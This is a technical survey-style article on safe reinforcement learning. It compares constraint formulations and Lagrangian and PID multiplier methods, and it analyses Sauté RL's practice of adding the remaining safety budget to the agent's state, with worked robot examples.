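# Safe reinforcement learning with the remaining safety budget in the agent's state

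## Constrained decision problems and what it means to satisfy a constraint

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the harm the agent may do or the resources it may use. One common limit is a safety budget, the most total cost the agent may incur in an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Some methods give the agent the unspent part of that budget as an extra observation. The best known, *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), aims to keep every episode within budget. Most work in the field keeps only the average over many episodes within budget, which is a much weaker requirement. The case for showing the agent its budget depends heavily on which requirement one wants to meet.

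### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$, chooses an action $a_t$ and receives the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$; the environment then moves to a new state drawn from $P$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a warehouse robot, the state might include its position and speed and the positions of nearby people, and the reward might be one point per parcel delivered.

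A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends on the current state alone and applies the same rule at every step. It is deterministic if it assigns one action to each state, and randomised if it draws the action from probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far in the episode. The sequence of states and actions in an episode is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

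$$R = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of its face value.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of a policy that starts in state $s$. The best achievable value, $V^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The best value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Given $V^*$, an agent can therefore act optimally by taking the maximising action in the current state, without comparing whole futures. So a finite MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, and remembering the past would not improve on it. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a neural network, called the critic, to estimate a value function of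 this kind.

### Four ways to limit a random total

A constrained MDP adds a second signal, a nonnegative cost $l(s,a)$, and a safety budget $d$. The robot might incur one unit of cost for each second it spends too close to a person. The total cost of a trajectory is

$$C = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma_l^t\, l(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\gamma_l$ is a separate discount factor for cost. Theory usually takes $\gamma_l < 1$. Experiments with episodes of finite length often set it to 1, because a collision late in an episode is as bad as an early one.

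Since transitions and policies can be random, $C$ is random too, and "keep the cost within $d$" can mean more than one thing. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, some of which limit the cost of each step. Four are relevant to a budget on the total cost.

The most popular is the average-cost constraint, $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$. It has the same mathematical form as the objective, which makes it convenient.

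A chance constraint limits the probability that a trajectory's total cost $C$ exceeds the budget $d$, requiring $\mathbb{P}(C > d) \le \delta$ for some tolerated probability $\delta$. An equivalent form uses the value at risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{c : \mathbb{P}(C \le c) \ge \alpha\}$, which is the smallest level that the cost stays within with probability at least $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1 - \delta$, the constraint is $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$.

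Value at risk ignores how bad the bad cases are. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, therefore also treat the conditional value at risk,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu} \Big\{ \nu + \tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(C - \nu)^+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(x)^+$ means $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. This is the average cost over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of trajectories, and the constraint requires it to be at most $d$.

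Finally, the almost-sure constraint requires $\mathbb{P}(C \le d) = 1$. Violations have probability zero.

Suppose the robot takes a crowded corridor in half its episodes, at a total cost of 50, and an empty one in the other half, at a cost of 0. The budget is 25.

| Constraint | Requirement | Cost 0 or 50, each with probability 1/2, and $d = 25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | Holds: the mean is exactly 25 |
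| Chance | $\mathbb{P}(C > d) \le \delta$ | Fails for every $\delta$ below 1/2 |
| CVaR | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ | Fails for every $\alpha$ above 0 |
| Almost sure | $\mathbb{P}(C \le d) = 1$ | Fails |

Half of the policy's trajectories have a cost of 50, double the budget of 25, and the other half have a cost of 0, so the policy satisfies the average-cost constraint. The CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of trajectories, is $25/(1-\alpha)$ for $\alpha$ up to 1/2 and 50 beyond that, so it exceeds the budget for any $\alpha > 0$.

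The almost-sure constraint implies the other three, and a CVaR constraint implies both the average-cost constraint and the chance constraint at the same $\alpha$. The average-cost and chance constraints do not imply each other. A policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in 5% of episodes and zero otherwise meets a chance constraint with $\delta = 0.05$, but its mean cost is 50, twice the budget.

A constraint on the mean cost implies a chance constraint if its budget is tight enough. Because cost is nonnegative, Markov's inequality gives $\mathbb{P}(C > d) \le \mathbb{E}[C]/d$. Guaranteeing at most a 5% chance of exceeding a budget of 25 this way requires a mean cost of 1.25 or less, which may rule out most useful behaviour. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that a suitable expected-cost constraint can imply a constraint on the probability of leaving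 a set of safe states, but that the two are not equivalent.

### The Lagrangian method

The standard way to handle an average-cost constraint is to turn it into a price. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $J_l(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. A Lagrangian method solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda \big( J_l(\pi) - d \big),$$

where the weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. If a policy's average cost is over budget, the inner minimisation can make the expression as low as it likes by raising $\lambda$, so the outer maximisation rejects that policy. If the average cost is under budget, the best $\lambda$ is 0 and only the return remains. The max-min problem therefore has the same solution as the constrained one. For any fixed $\lambda$, moreover, the policy's side of it is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda l$ (given equal discount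 factors), which any reinforcement learning algorithm can tackle.

In practice the two sides take turns. The algorithm improves the policy for a while at the current $\lambda$, estimates the average cost from fresh episodes, and then sets

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_l(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

with a step size $K_I$. If the average cost is 45, the budget 25 and the step size 0.01, the multiplier goes up by 0.2.

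This rule tends to make the cost oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains why in terms of control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past errors, an approach known as integral control. The sum grows as long as the cost is over budget, so the penalty is heaviest when the cost gets back down to $d$. This pushes the cost well below budget, the sum shrinks until the penalty is too light, and the cost climbs again. Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillation, or an overshoot that took long to settle, in most of the environments they tried from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. Updating the multiplier more slowly does not solve the problem. Convergence proofs generally assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, but this allows many over-budget policies before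 the penalty takes full effect.

The mathematics looks like a mass on a spring. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $f = -J_r$ and $g = J_l - d$. In continuous time, and for the simpler case of an equality constraint, the coupled updates give

$$\ddot{\theta} + A\dot{\theta} + \alpha\, g\, \nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g,$$

where $\alpha$ is here the multiplier's learning rate and the matrix $A$ plays the part of friction. With too little friction the system swings back and forth. Stooke and colleagues add a term to the multiplier that is proportional to the current error, with strength $\beta$, and show that it adds $\beta \nabla g \nabla g^\top$ to the friction matrix. That extra part can only increase the damping.

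Their full rule is a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D\, \partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess of average cost over budget, $I$ is the running sum of past excesses (never below zero) and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, set to zero if the cost fell. The derivative term can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the budget. Setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ gives the ordinary method. In one of the harder Safety Gym tasks, which has a four-legged robot press buttons, a proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested and kept the return high. A very large $K_I$ also removed the oscillations, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the return.

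This adds two constants to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) points out, and they may be harder to tune than the original results suggest. *LOCU* (2026) reports that with several constraints at once, tracking is stable only in a narrow range of settings. Another remedy, used by Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, is an augmented Lagrangian, whose penalty grows with the square of the excess cost. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) replace the multiplier update with a response that changes smoothly. They note that for a fixed policy, the exact best multiplier jumps from zero to its cap as the mean cost crosses the budget, even when the cost estimate is perfect.

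PID control steadies the mean cost from one training iteration to the next, but it does not narrow the spread across trajectories, so it does not guarantee that each trajectory stays within budget. The controller's input is the estimated mean cost. For the robot whose trajectories cost either 0 or 50 against a budget of 25, that mean is exactly on target, so the controller has no error to correct.

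### The algorithms underneath

A Lagrangian method needs an ordinary algorithm for the policy step, and three are common in this literature. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) improves the policy in steps small enough that the new action probabilities stay close to the old ones. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also aims to keep changes small, but with less computation, by using a clipped objective that removes the incentive for large changes. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience and rewards the policy for keeping its actions random, which helps exploration. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is itself a safe method that extends TRPO by adding the average-cost constraint to each policy step instead of learning a multiplier over many steps.

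Such algorithms can behave as in the corridor example. On a simulated double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found that both CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost met the budget, but the cost of individual trajectories varied widely.

### When the current state is enough

An agent in an ordinary MDP needs no memory to act optimally. How much it can gain from seeing its remaining budget depends on whether this is still true under a constraint. Sootla and colleagues say it is unclear whether a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal under an average-cost constraint. For the standard discounted problem, a classical theorem shows that stationary randomised policies suffice, because for any history-dependent policy, some stationary randomised policy has the same expected return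 and expected cost. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) cites Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs for this result.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof for finitely many states and actions. Define the occupancy measure of a policy as the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

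$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The expected return is then $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, and the expected cost is the same sum with $l$ in place of $r$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return and the same expected cost. Given any policy with occupancy measure $\nu$, even one that depends on the history, we can define a stationary policy $\pi'(a \mid s) = \nu(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \nu(s,a')$. The state frequencies of both policies solve the same system of linear equations, which has only one solution, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure.

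An optimal policy for the average-cost problem may have to be randomised. Suppose the robot chooses once between the crowded corridor, with reward 1 and cost 50, and the empty one, with reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is again 25. Always taking the crowded corridor breaks the average-cost constraint, and always taking the empty one earns no reward. The best policy flips a fair coin and earns 1/2 on average. The resulting 0-or-50 cost distribution is therefore optimal for this problem, not a failure of training. The right multiplier $\lambda$ is 0.02, which makes both corridors worth exactly zero under the reward $r - \lambda l$. Every policy is then optimal for that reward, including the one that always takes the crowded corridor. The blog post's general lesson is that knowing the best multiplier does not by itself yield a policy that meets the constraint.

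Little randomness is needed, though. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a feasible problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With a single budget, this policy randomizes between two actions in at most one state.

The theorem assumes that reward and cost share one discount factor. When the factors differ, *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves only that some optimal policy becomes stationary from some step onward. Sootla and colleagues allow two factors, so their doubt has some basis. In episodes of fixed length, the state must also include the time step. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that an optimal stationary policy may not exist for tasks that never end, when reward and cost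 are averaged per step over the long run.

A more basic limit is that the proof concerns only expectations. For example, a robot might make two trips per episode, each through a crowded corridor at a cost of 25 or an empty one at no cost, with a budget of 25 and no discounting of cost. One policy flips a coin at the start and takes the crowded corridor on both trips or on neither. Another takes it on exactly one trip, chosen by a coin flip. Both policies use the crowded corridor with probability 1/2 on each trip, so their occupancy measures and average costs are identical. But the first exceeds the budget in half of all episodes and the second never does, so only the second satisfies an almost-sure constraint.

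## The remaining budget as part of the state

A policy that depends only on the physical state must treat two robots in the same spot alike, even if one has used its whole safety budget and the other has used none. This can make the policy worse even when there is only one decision to make.

### A junction with a hidden past

Suppose a delivery robot has a safety budget of 2 for its whole trip. When it reaches a certain junction, it has used either 0 or 2 of the budget, each with probability 1/2, depending on how busy the first corridor was. From the junction it can take a shortcut, which uses 2 and earns a reward of 10, or a detour, which uses none and earns 4. Nothing at the junction shows how much of the budget the robot has used.

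A budget-blind policy must take the shortcut with the same probability $p$, whatever happened earlier. Its expected reward is $10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p$, and its expected total cost is $1 + 2p$. The total cost exceeds 2 only when the robot has already incurred a cost of 2 and then takes the shortcut, which happens with probability $p/2$. If the robot must never violate the budget, $p$ has to be 0 and the expected reward is 4. The average-cost constraint $1 + 2p \le 2$ is looser. It allows $p = 1/2$, which gives an expected reward of 7, but a quarter of all trajectories then have a total cost of 4.

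Now let the robot observe its remaining budget, which is either 2 or 0. It can take the shortcut when it has 2 left and the detour when it has nothing left. The total cost is 2 on every trip, and the expected reward is $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 7$.

| Policy | Probability of the shortcut | Expected reward | Mean total cost | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget-blind, must never violate | 0 | 4 | 1 | None |
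| Budget-blind, average constraint | 1/2 | 7 | 2 | 1/4 of trajectories |
| Budget-aware | 1 with 2 left, 0 with nothing left | 7 | 2 | None |

Letting the agent see the budget raises the expected reward from 4 to 7 under the almost-sure constraint, but doesn't raise it under the average constraint. Any policy that meets the average constraint can spend at most 1 on average at the junction, so it takes the shortcut at most half the time and its expected reward is at most 7. This agrees with the theorem that stationary randomised policies suffice for average constraints.

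Observing the remaining budget makes the safe policy possible, but the training objective still has to favour it over unsafe ones. For example, a budget-aware policy could take the shortcut only when the robot has no budget left. Its total costs are 0 and 4, so it also earns 7 and meets the average constraint, yet it exceeds the budget on half of its trips.

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with no randomness in the costs. A robot uses up its budget as it spends time in a hazardous area on the way to its goal. Two routes through the area are each within budget, but they cross, and a robot that switches routes at the crossing can end up over budget. Sootla and colleagues conclude that the remaining budget is often crucial for average constraints too. Where the theorem applies, it contradicts this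 as a claim about the best achievable averages. The conclusion is more plausible as a claim about what learning algorithms find in practice, since a policy that doesn't observe the remaining budget may need exactly the right amount of randomness at the crossing.

An experiment with Sauté RL shows that an agent under a strict constraint can do worse when it can't see its remaining budget. Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the agent's observations but kept the penalty for overspending. On the double pendulum with a budget of 40, the trained policy had much lower safety costs than with the full method, but it did the task considerably worse. It acted cautiously because it couldn't tell how much budget was left, much like the robot that can't see its budget and always takes the detour. On a single pendulum that the agent has to swing upright, the same change did little harm.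 Every test episode there starts from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at a given time is similar in all of them, and observing it adds little.

### Deriving the update rule

To carry the remaining budget in the state, the environment needs a rule that computes its next value from what is known at the current step. Without discounting, the rule is to subtract the latest cost. With a cost discount factor $\gamma_l < 1$, the unspent budget before step $t$ is

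$$W_t = d - \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma_l^k\, l(s_k, a_k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \gamma_l^t\, l(s_t, a_t).$$

Computing $W_{t+1}$ requires the time step $t$ as well as $W_t$, the state and the action, because the factor $\gamma_l^t$ discounts each cost. With $\gamma_l = 0.9$, a cost of 1 reduces the budget by 1 at step 0 but by only about 0.35 at step 10.

Sootla and colleagues avoid the clock by tracking a rescaled balance, $z_t = W_t / \gamma_l^t$. Substituting the rule for $W_{t+1}$ gives

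$$z_{t+1} = \frac{W_t - \gamma_l^t\, l(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma_l^{t+1}} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma_l}, \qquad z_0 = d,$$

or, in short, $z' = (z - l)/\gamma_l$. The time step has dropped out. The transition probabilities of the augmented MDP are

$$\tilde P(s', z' \mid s, z, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\; \mathbf{1}\!\left[ z' = \frac{z - l(s,a)}{\gamma_l} \right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They depend only on the current pair $(s, z)$ and the action, which is exactly the Markov property. (Sootla and colleagues call these transitions "non-stationary". That looks like a slip, since the rescaling removes the dependence on time.) If the cost also depends on the state where the robot lands, $z'$ becomes random, but the pair $(s, z)$ is still Markovian.

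The rescaled balance has a simple meaning. Subtract the costs already paid from both sides of the constraint, divide by $\gamma_l^t$, and it becomes

$$\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_l^{\,k-t}\, l(s_k, a_k) \le z_t.$$

This is the original constraint with step $t$ as the starting point and $z_t$ as the budget, so in effect the agent begins a new constrained problem at every step.

If $d = 10$, $\gamma_l = 0.9$ and every step has a cost of 1, then $z = (10 - 1)/0.9 = 10$ after one step, and it stays at 10 forever even though the robot keeps incurring costs. The discounted total of all its costs is $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$, which is exactly the budget, and the costs remaining at any later step also total 10 when discounted from that step. In the original units, the unspent budget shrinks as $W_t = 10 \times 0.9^t$.

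The value 10 is a tipping point. For this stream of costs, the update multiplies any distance from 10 by $1/0.9$ at each step:

$$z_t - 10 = \frac{d - 10}{0.9^{\,t}}.$$

With an initial budget of 11, the remaining budget $z$ grows without limit, and with an initial budget of 9 it first becomes negative after 22 steps. In general, $z$ rises whenever the step's cost is below $(1 - \gamma_l)z$. Under discounting, the remaining budget can therefore grow even while the agent incurs costs, because future costs count for less than present ones.

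A negative balance stays negative, because if $z < 0$ and $l \ge 0$, then $(z - l)/\gamma_l$ is also negative. The total cost therefore stays within $d$ exactly when $z_t \ge 0$ at every step. Sootla and colleagues use this to turn one constraint on a whole trajectory into a test at each step, and the reshaped reward depends on that test. The argument requires nonnegative costs. If a robot with a budget of 2 could incur a cost of 3 and later a cost of $-2$, its total cost would be within budget even though its balance had been negative along the way.

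### Normalisation

Budgets come in all sizes, and neural networks tend to train better when their inputs have similar scales. Sootla and colleagues therefore divide the balance by the budget. Writing $\bar z = z/d$, the rule becomes

$$\bar z' = \frac{\bar z - l/d}{\gamma_l}, \qquad \bar z_0 = 1.$$

They describe this as the only trick in their implementation, and it changes nothing in the theory, since it only relabels the states.

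They also write that the normalised balance always lies between zero and one. This holds only if there is no discounting and the trajectory has not yet exceeded the budget. With $\gamma_l = 0.9$ and no costs, $\bar z$ rises to 1.11 after one step and 2.87 after ten. Without discounting, a robot that incurs a cost of 4 against a budget of 2 ends with $\bar z = -1$, because the published update code subtracts costs without a floor at zero. Their experiments all use $\gamma_l = 1$, so the balance never rises above one there, but it still falls below zero in any trajectory that exceeds the budget.

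For long episodes, a discount factor below 1 can make the balance very large. With $\gamma_l = 0.99$ and no costs, $\bar z$ passes 23,000 after 1,000 steps. If no step can cost more than $l_{\max}$, the balance can be capped at $l_{\max}/(1 - \gamma_l)$ without losing useful information, because the discounted cost of the entire future cannot exceed that level and all higher balances are equally safe. In the example with $d = 10$, the budget can never be exceeded if no step can cost more than 1.

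Dividing by $d$ also removes the absolute size of the budget from the observation. A value of 0.5 means 20 units remain when the budget is 40, but 40 units remain when it is 80. A policy meant for several budgets therefore needs either the same divisor for all of them or the budget itself as an extra input.

In code, this is a wrapper around the simulated environment that sets the remaining budget to 1 when an episode begins, updates it after each action and adds it to the agent's observation. The learning algorithm needs almost no changes. Unlike an agent that does not observe its budget, the trained agent must keep measuring its costs after training, because it needs them to compute its next observation. This is easy for fuel or time, but harder when the costs during training came from a simulator that could detect every near miss.

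### Earlier versions of the idea

Sootla and colleagues trace the construction to control theory, and in particular to Daryin and Kurzhanski (2005), in *Nonlinear Control Synthesis under Double Constraints*. The problem there is to steer a system whose state $x$ follows

$$\dot x = A x + B u + C v,$$

where $u$ is the control and $v$ an unknown disturbance. Two kinds of limit apply to the control. At each moment it must stay within a given set, as an engine has a maximum thrust, and its squared size, added up over the whole period, must not exceed a given amount, rather like a limit on energy. The second limit concerns the entire past, which does not suit dynamic programming. The remedy is an extra state variable $k$ that starts at the permitted amount and runs down as

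$$\dot k = -\|u\|_R^2,$$

where $R$ is a weighting matrix. The limit on the whole period then becomes a condition on the endpoint, $k \ge 0$. Daryin and Kurzhanski assume that the matrices and the bounds on the disturbance are known, so their controller is computed, not learned.

A similar variable appeared in work on risk. In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, Bäuerle and Ott (2011) minimise the CVaR (also called average value at risk) of the total discounted cost $C$ and show that this reduces to an ordinary MDP with an extended state space. The definition of CVaR as a minimum over a threshold $\nu$ suggests why. For a fixed $\nu$, the only difficult part is the expected excess $\mathbb{E}[(C - \nu)^+]$. A variable that starts at $\nu$ and decreases with every cost contains everything about the past needed to compute this excess at the end. The last step is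 an ordinary search over $\nu$.

Chow and colleagues brought this construction to reinforcement learning with a CVaR constraint. Their extra variable $x$ follows the rule that Sauté RL later used, $x' = (x - l)/\gamma$, with one discount factor $\gamma$ for both reward and cost. In terms of reward, the agent receives $r$ as usual and pays a single penalty when the episode ends,

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,(-x)^+,$$

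where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. If the episode ends at step $T$, then $x_T = (\nu - C)/\gamma^T$. Discounting the penalty by $\gamma^T$ cancels the rescaling and leaves $(C - \nu)^+$, the excess in the CVaR formula.

The main difference from Sauté RL is that the variable starts at $\nu$, which the algorithm adjusts during training along with the policy and the multiplier. The best value of $\nu$ is the value at risk, and by definition up to a fraction $1-\alpha$ of trajectories may exceed that level. A negative $x$ is therefore normal in a bad episode, whereas a negative $z$ in Sauté RL is a violation. Sootla and colleagues point out that starting from $d$, as Sauté RL does, lets them attach the method to other algorithms and change the budget without changing the construction.

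The two groups disagree about what the earlier theory proves. Chow and colleagues cite Bäuerle and Ott, along with Ott's 2010 thesis, for the claim that problems with a CVaR constraint have a deterministic optimal policy that depends only on the time step, the current state and the cost so far. Sootla and colleagues read those works as covering only the unconstrained problem of minimising CVaR, and suspect a gap. The one-off choice between corridors supports Sootla and colleagues, at least on determinism. The crowded corridor gives a reward of 1 at a cost of 50, the other has no reward or cost, and the limit is 25. A policy that takes the crowded corridor with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$ has a CVaR of exactly 25 and a positive expected reward, whereas the only deterministic policy within the limit earns nothing. So an optimal policy under a CVaR constraint may have to be random, just as under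 an average constraint.

The same method works for value at risk. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) sets the final value to 1 if the extra variable is still nonnegative and 0 otherwise. The expected final value is then the probability that the variable ends nonnegative, and dynamic programming can optimise it like any other expected value.

### Episodes that end when the budget runs out

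The closest forerunner of Sauté RL in its treatment of single episodes is *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020). In their setting, an episode ends after a fixed number of steps or when the total cost exceeds the budget, whichever comes first. Examples are a video game in which the player's energy runs out and a robot on a battery. They argue that the policy should depend on both the state and the remaining budget.

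One example shows how this problem differs from the average-cost one. The budget is 0.5. A safe action costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. A risky action costs 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads to a reward of 0.8 if the episode is still running. The risky action's mean cost is 0.5, so an algorithm for average constraints allows it and predicts a reward of 0.8. But half of the episodes end before the reward arrives, so the average reward is only 0.4, and the safe action is better.

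Another of their examples is almost the same as the junction. A first move costs 0 or 1 at random, and the agent then chooses between a free action that leads to a reward of 0.5 and an action that costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 1. But their budget is 0.5, so a first cost of 1 ends the episode, and the agent only ever makes the choice with its full budget left. A budget of 1 would fix the example, because the agent would then choose with either 1 or 0 left, and the better action would depend on which.

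A remaining budget of exactly zero also needs care, because the definition ends an episode when the cost exceeds the budget, while Chen and colleagues' Bellman equation already sets the value to zero when the remaining budget is zero. At the junction, a robot with no budget left would then lose its zero-cost detour, and the best expected reward would fall from 7 to 5.

Ending the episode is also a weak deterrent, because the agent loses only the reward it could still have earned. If the risky action above led to a reward of 1.2 whenever it stayed within budget, its expected reward would be 0.6, and the optimal policy would take it and exceed the budget in half of all episodes.

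Chen and colleagues also address a drawback of the larger state, which is that the agent has more to learn. With $S$ physical states, $m$ budget levels per unit of cost and a budget of $B$, there are about $S \cdot Bm$ pairs of physical state and remaining budget. With $n$ separate budgets, there are about $S \cdot (Bm)^n$ combinations. Treating each combination as unrelated to the others gives a bound on regret (the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy) of order $\sqrt{HSAT(Bm)^n}$, where $H$ is the episode length, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the total number of steps.

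Most of that learning would be redundant. The cost of an action does not depend on how much budget is left, and the subtraction that follows is known in advance. One observed step at a balance of 10 therefore also shows what would have happened at a balance of 5. By estimating only the physical transitions and the cost distributions, Chen and colleagues reduce the bound to order

$$\sqrt{nHSAT\,\big(\log(SAT) + n \log(Bm)\big)},$$

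in which the number of budget levels appears only inside a logarithm. The amount of computation still grows with the budget, and exponentially with the number of budgets. Yu and colleagues use the same fact for tasks that never end: their extra variable tracks accumulated violation by a known rule, so their algorithm has to estimate only the original transition probabilities. Sauté RL's wrapper does not exploit this. Sootla and colleagues list the larger state as a possible cost in sample efficiency and suggest using the known update to recover some of it.

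These savings assume that costs come in discrete units. With continuous costs, the value of a state can jump when the remaining budget changes slightly, and rounding the budget to a grid may miss the jump. Suppose an agent has a remaining budget of $b$ and can choose among actions that cost $b - \epsilon$, $b$ and $b + \epsilon$ and lead to rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The best reward it can get is 0.5. With $\epsilon$ more budget it could get 1, and with slightly less than $b$ it would get 0. Chen and colleagues suggest tolerating slight overspending or penalizing it in proportion to its size. A critic network faces a similar difficulty because it has to fit such jumps with a function that is usually continuous.

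### A multiplier in the state instead

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also enlarges the state, but with the Lagrange multiplier. It covers tasks that go on forever, with requirements on long-run averages. In its main example, an agent moves between a middle place and two outer ones. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each outer place and should otherwise spend as much time as possible in the middle. Choosing between the available moves with a fair coin is optimal, but no fixed multipliers lead an ordinary algorithm to that policy. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the middle as often as it can. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that outer place forever. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal for the combined reward, as in the choice between corridors.

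Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by training one policy that takes the multiplier as an input and is optimal for every value of it. During deployment, the usual Lagrangian update still changes the multiplier after each block of steps, by a step size $\eta$ times the gap between the block's average cost and the permitted average, but never takes it below zero. As the multiplier changes, the agent switches between policies, none of which has to meet the requirement by itself. They prove that the long-run averages still meet it with probability one, and that the average reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far a single step can be from its target. The agent also switches quickly because it has already learned the policy for the new multiplier. In the same example, a standard method that relearns its policy during deployment needed about 8,000 further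 rollouts to react after the multiplier crossed 1.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a memory of the accumulated shortfall, which makes it similar to a remaining budget. If it starts at zero, changes at every step and never hits the floor, it equals $\eta$ times the difference between the cost so far and the allowance so far. In that case, the multiplier and a clock would be enough to recover $z$. But the floor at zero discards part of this record, because it limits how much credit the agent can build up by staying under its allowance.

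The guarantee "with probability one" also concerns a different quantity, the average cost over an endless run, in which low-cost stretches can offset high-cost ones. Suppose the robot makes its trip through the junction repeatedly, and the multiplier $\lambda$ changes only between trips. The shortcut is worth $10 - 2\lambda$ and the detour 4, so the robot takes the shortcut while $\lambda$ is below 3 and the detour while it is above 3. The multiplier ends up fluctuating around 3, and the robot takes the shortcut on about half of its trips. Its long-run average cost is 2, as required. But the multiplier does not depend on the cost already incurred on the current trip, so about a quarter of the trips still cost 4.

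## Replacing the constraint with a penalty after the budget is spent

Showing an agent its remaining safety budget does not by itself train it to stay within that budget, so Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") also changes the reward. The agent receives the ordinary reward while its budget lasts and a penalty at every step after it overspends. This penalty replaces the separate constraint, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent.

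### The reshaped reward

Because costs are nonnegative, one constraint on the total cost is equivalent to requiring $z \ge 0$ at every step. Sootla and colleagues concede that it seems odd to trade one constraint for infinitely many. The advantage is that each of the new constraints concerns a single moment. Rewards also arrive one step at a time, so the constraint can move into the reward:

$$\tilde r_\infty(s, z, a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0, \\ -\infty & \text{if } z < 0. \end{cases}$$

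A policy that exceeds the budget with positive probability now has an expected return of $-\infty$, so it is worse than every policy that never exceeds the budget.

A critic network cannot fit infinite values, so in practice the penalty is a finite number $n$:

$$\tilde r_n(s, z, a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0, \\ -n & \text{if } z < 0. \end{cases}$$

The augmented MDP with this reward is the Sauté MDP. Its objective is the expected discounted sum of $\tilde r_n$, with no constraint attached. The safety cost and its discount factor now appear only in the transitions, and the budget appears only as the starting value $z_0 = d$. (Sootla and colleagues minimise a nonnegative task cost $c$ instead of maximising a reward. For rewards between 0 and $R$, setting $c = R - r$ converts one problem into the other, and a reward of $-n$ becomes a task cost of $R + n$.)

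After a violation, the penalty replaces the reward instead of being added to it. Every action then earns $-n$, so the agent has no incentive to limit further damage. Overspending by 3 gives the same return as overspending by 300 if both begin at the same step. If the agent can end the episode early, it has an incentive to do so, because that stops the penalties. In the Safety Gym task that Sootla and colleagues use, for example, the episode ends when the robot reaches its goal, so a robot that has overspent gets the highest return by reaching it as quickly as possible, even by an unsafe route.

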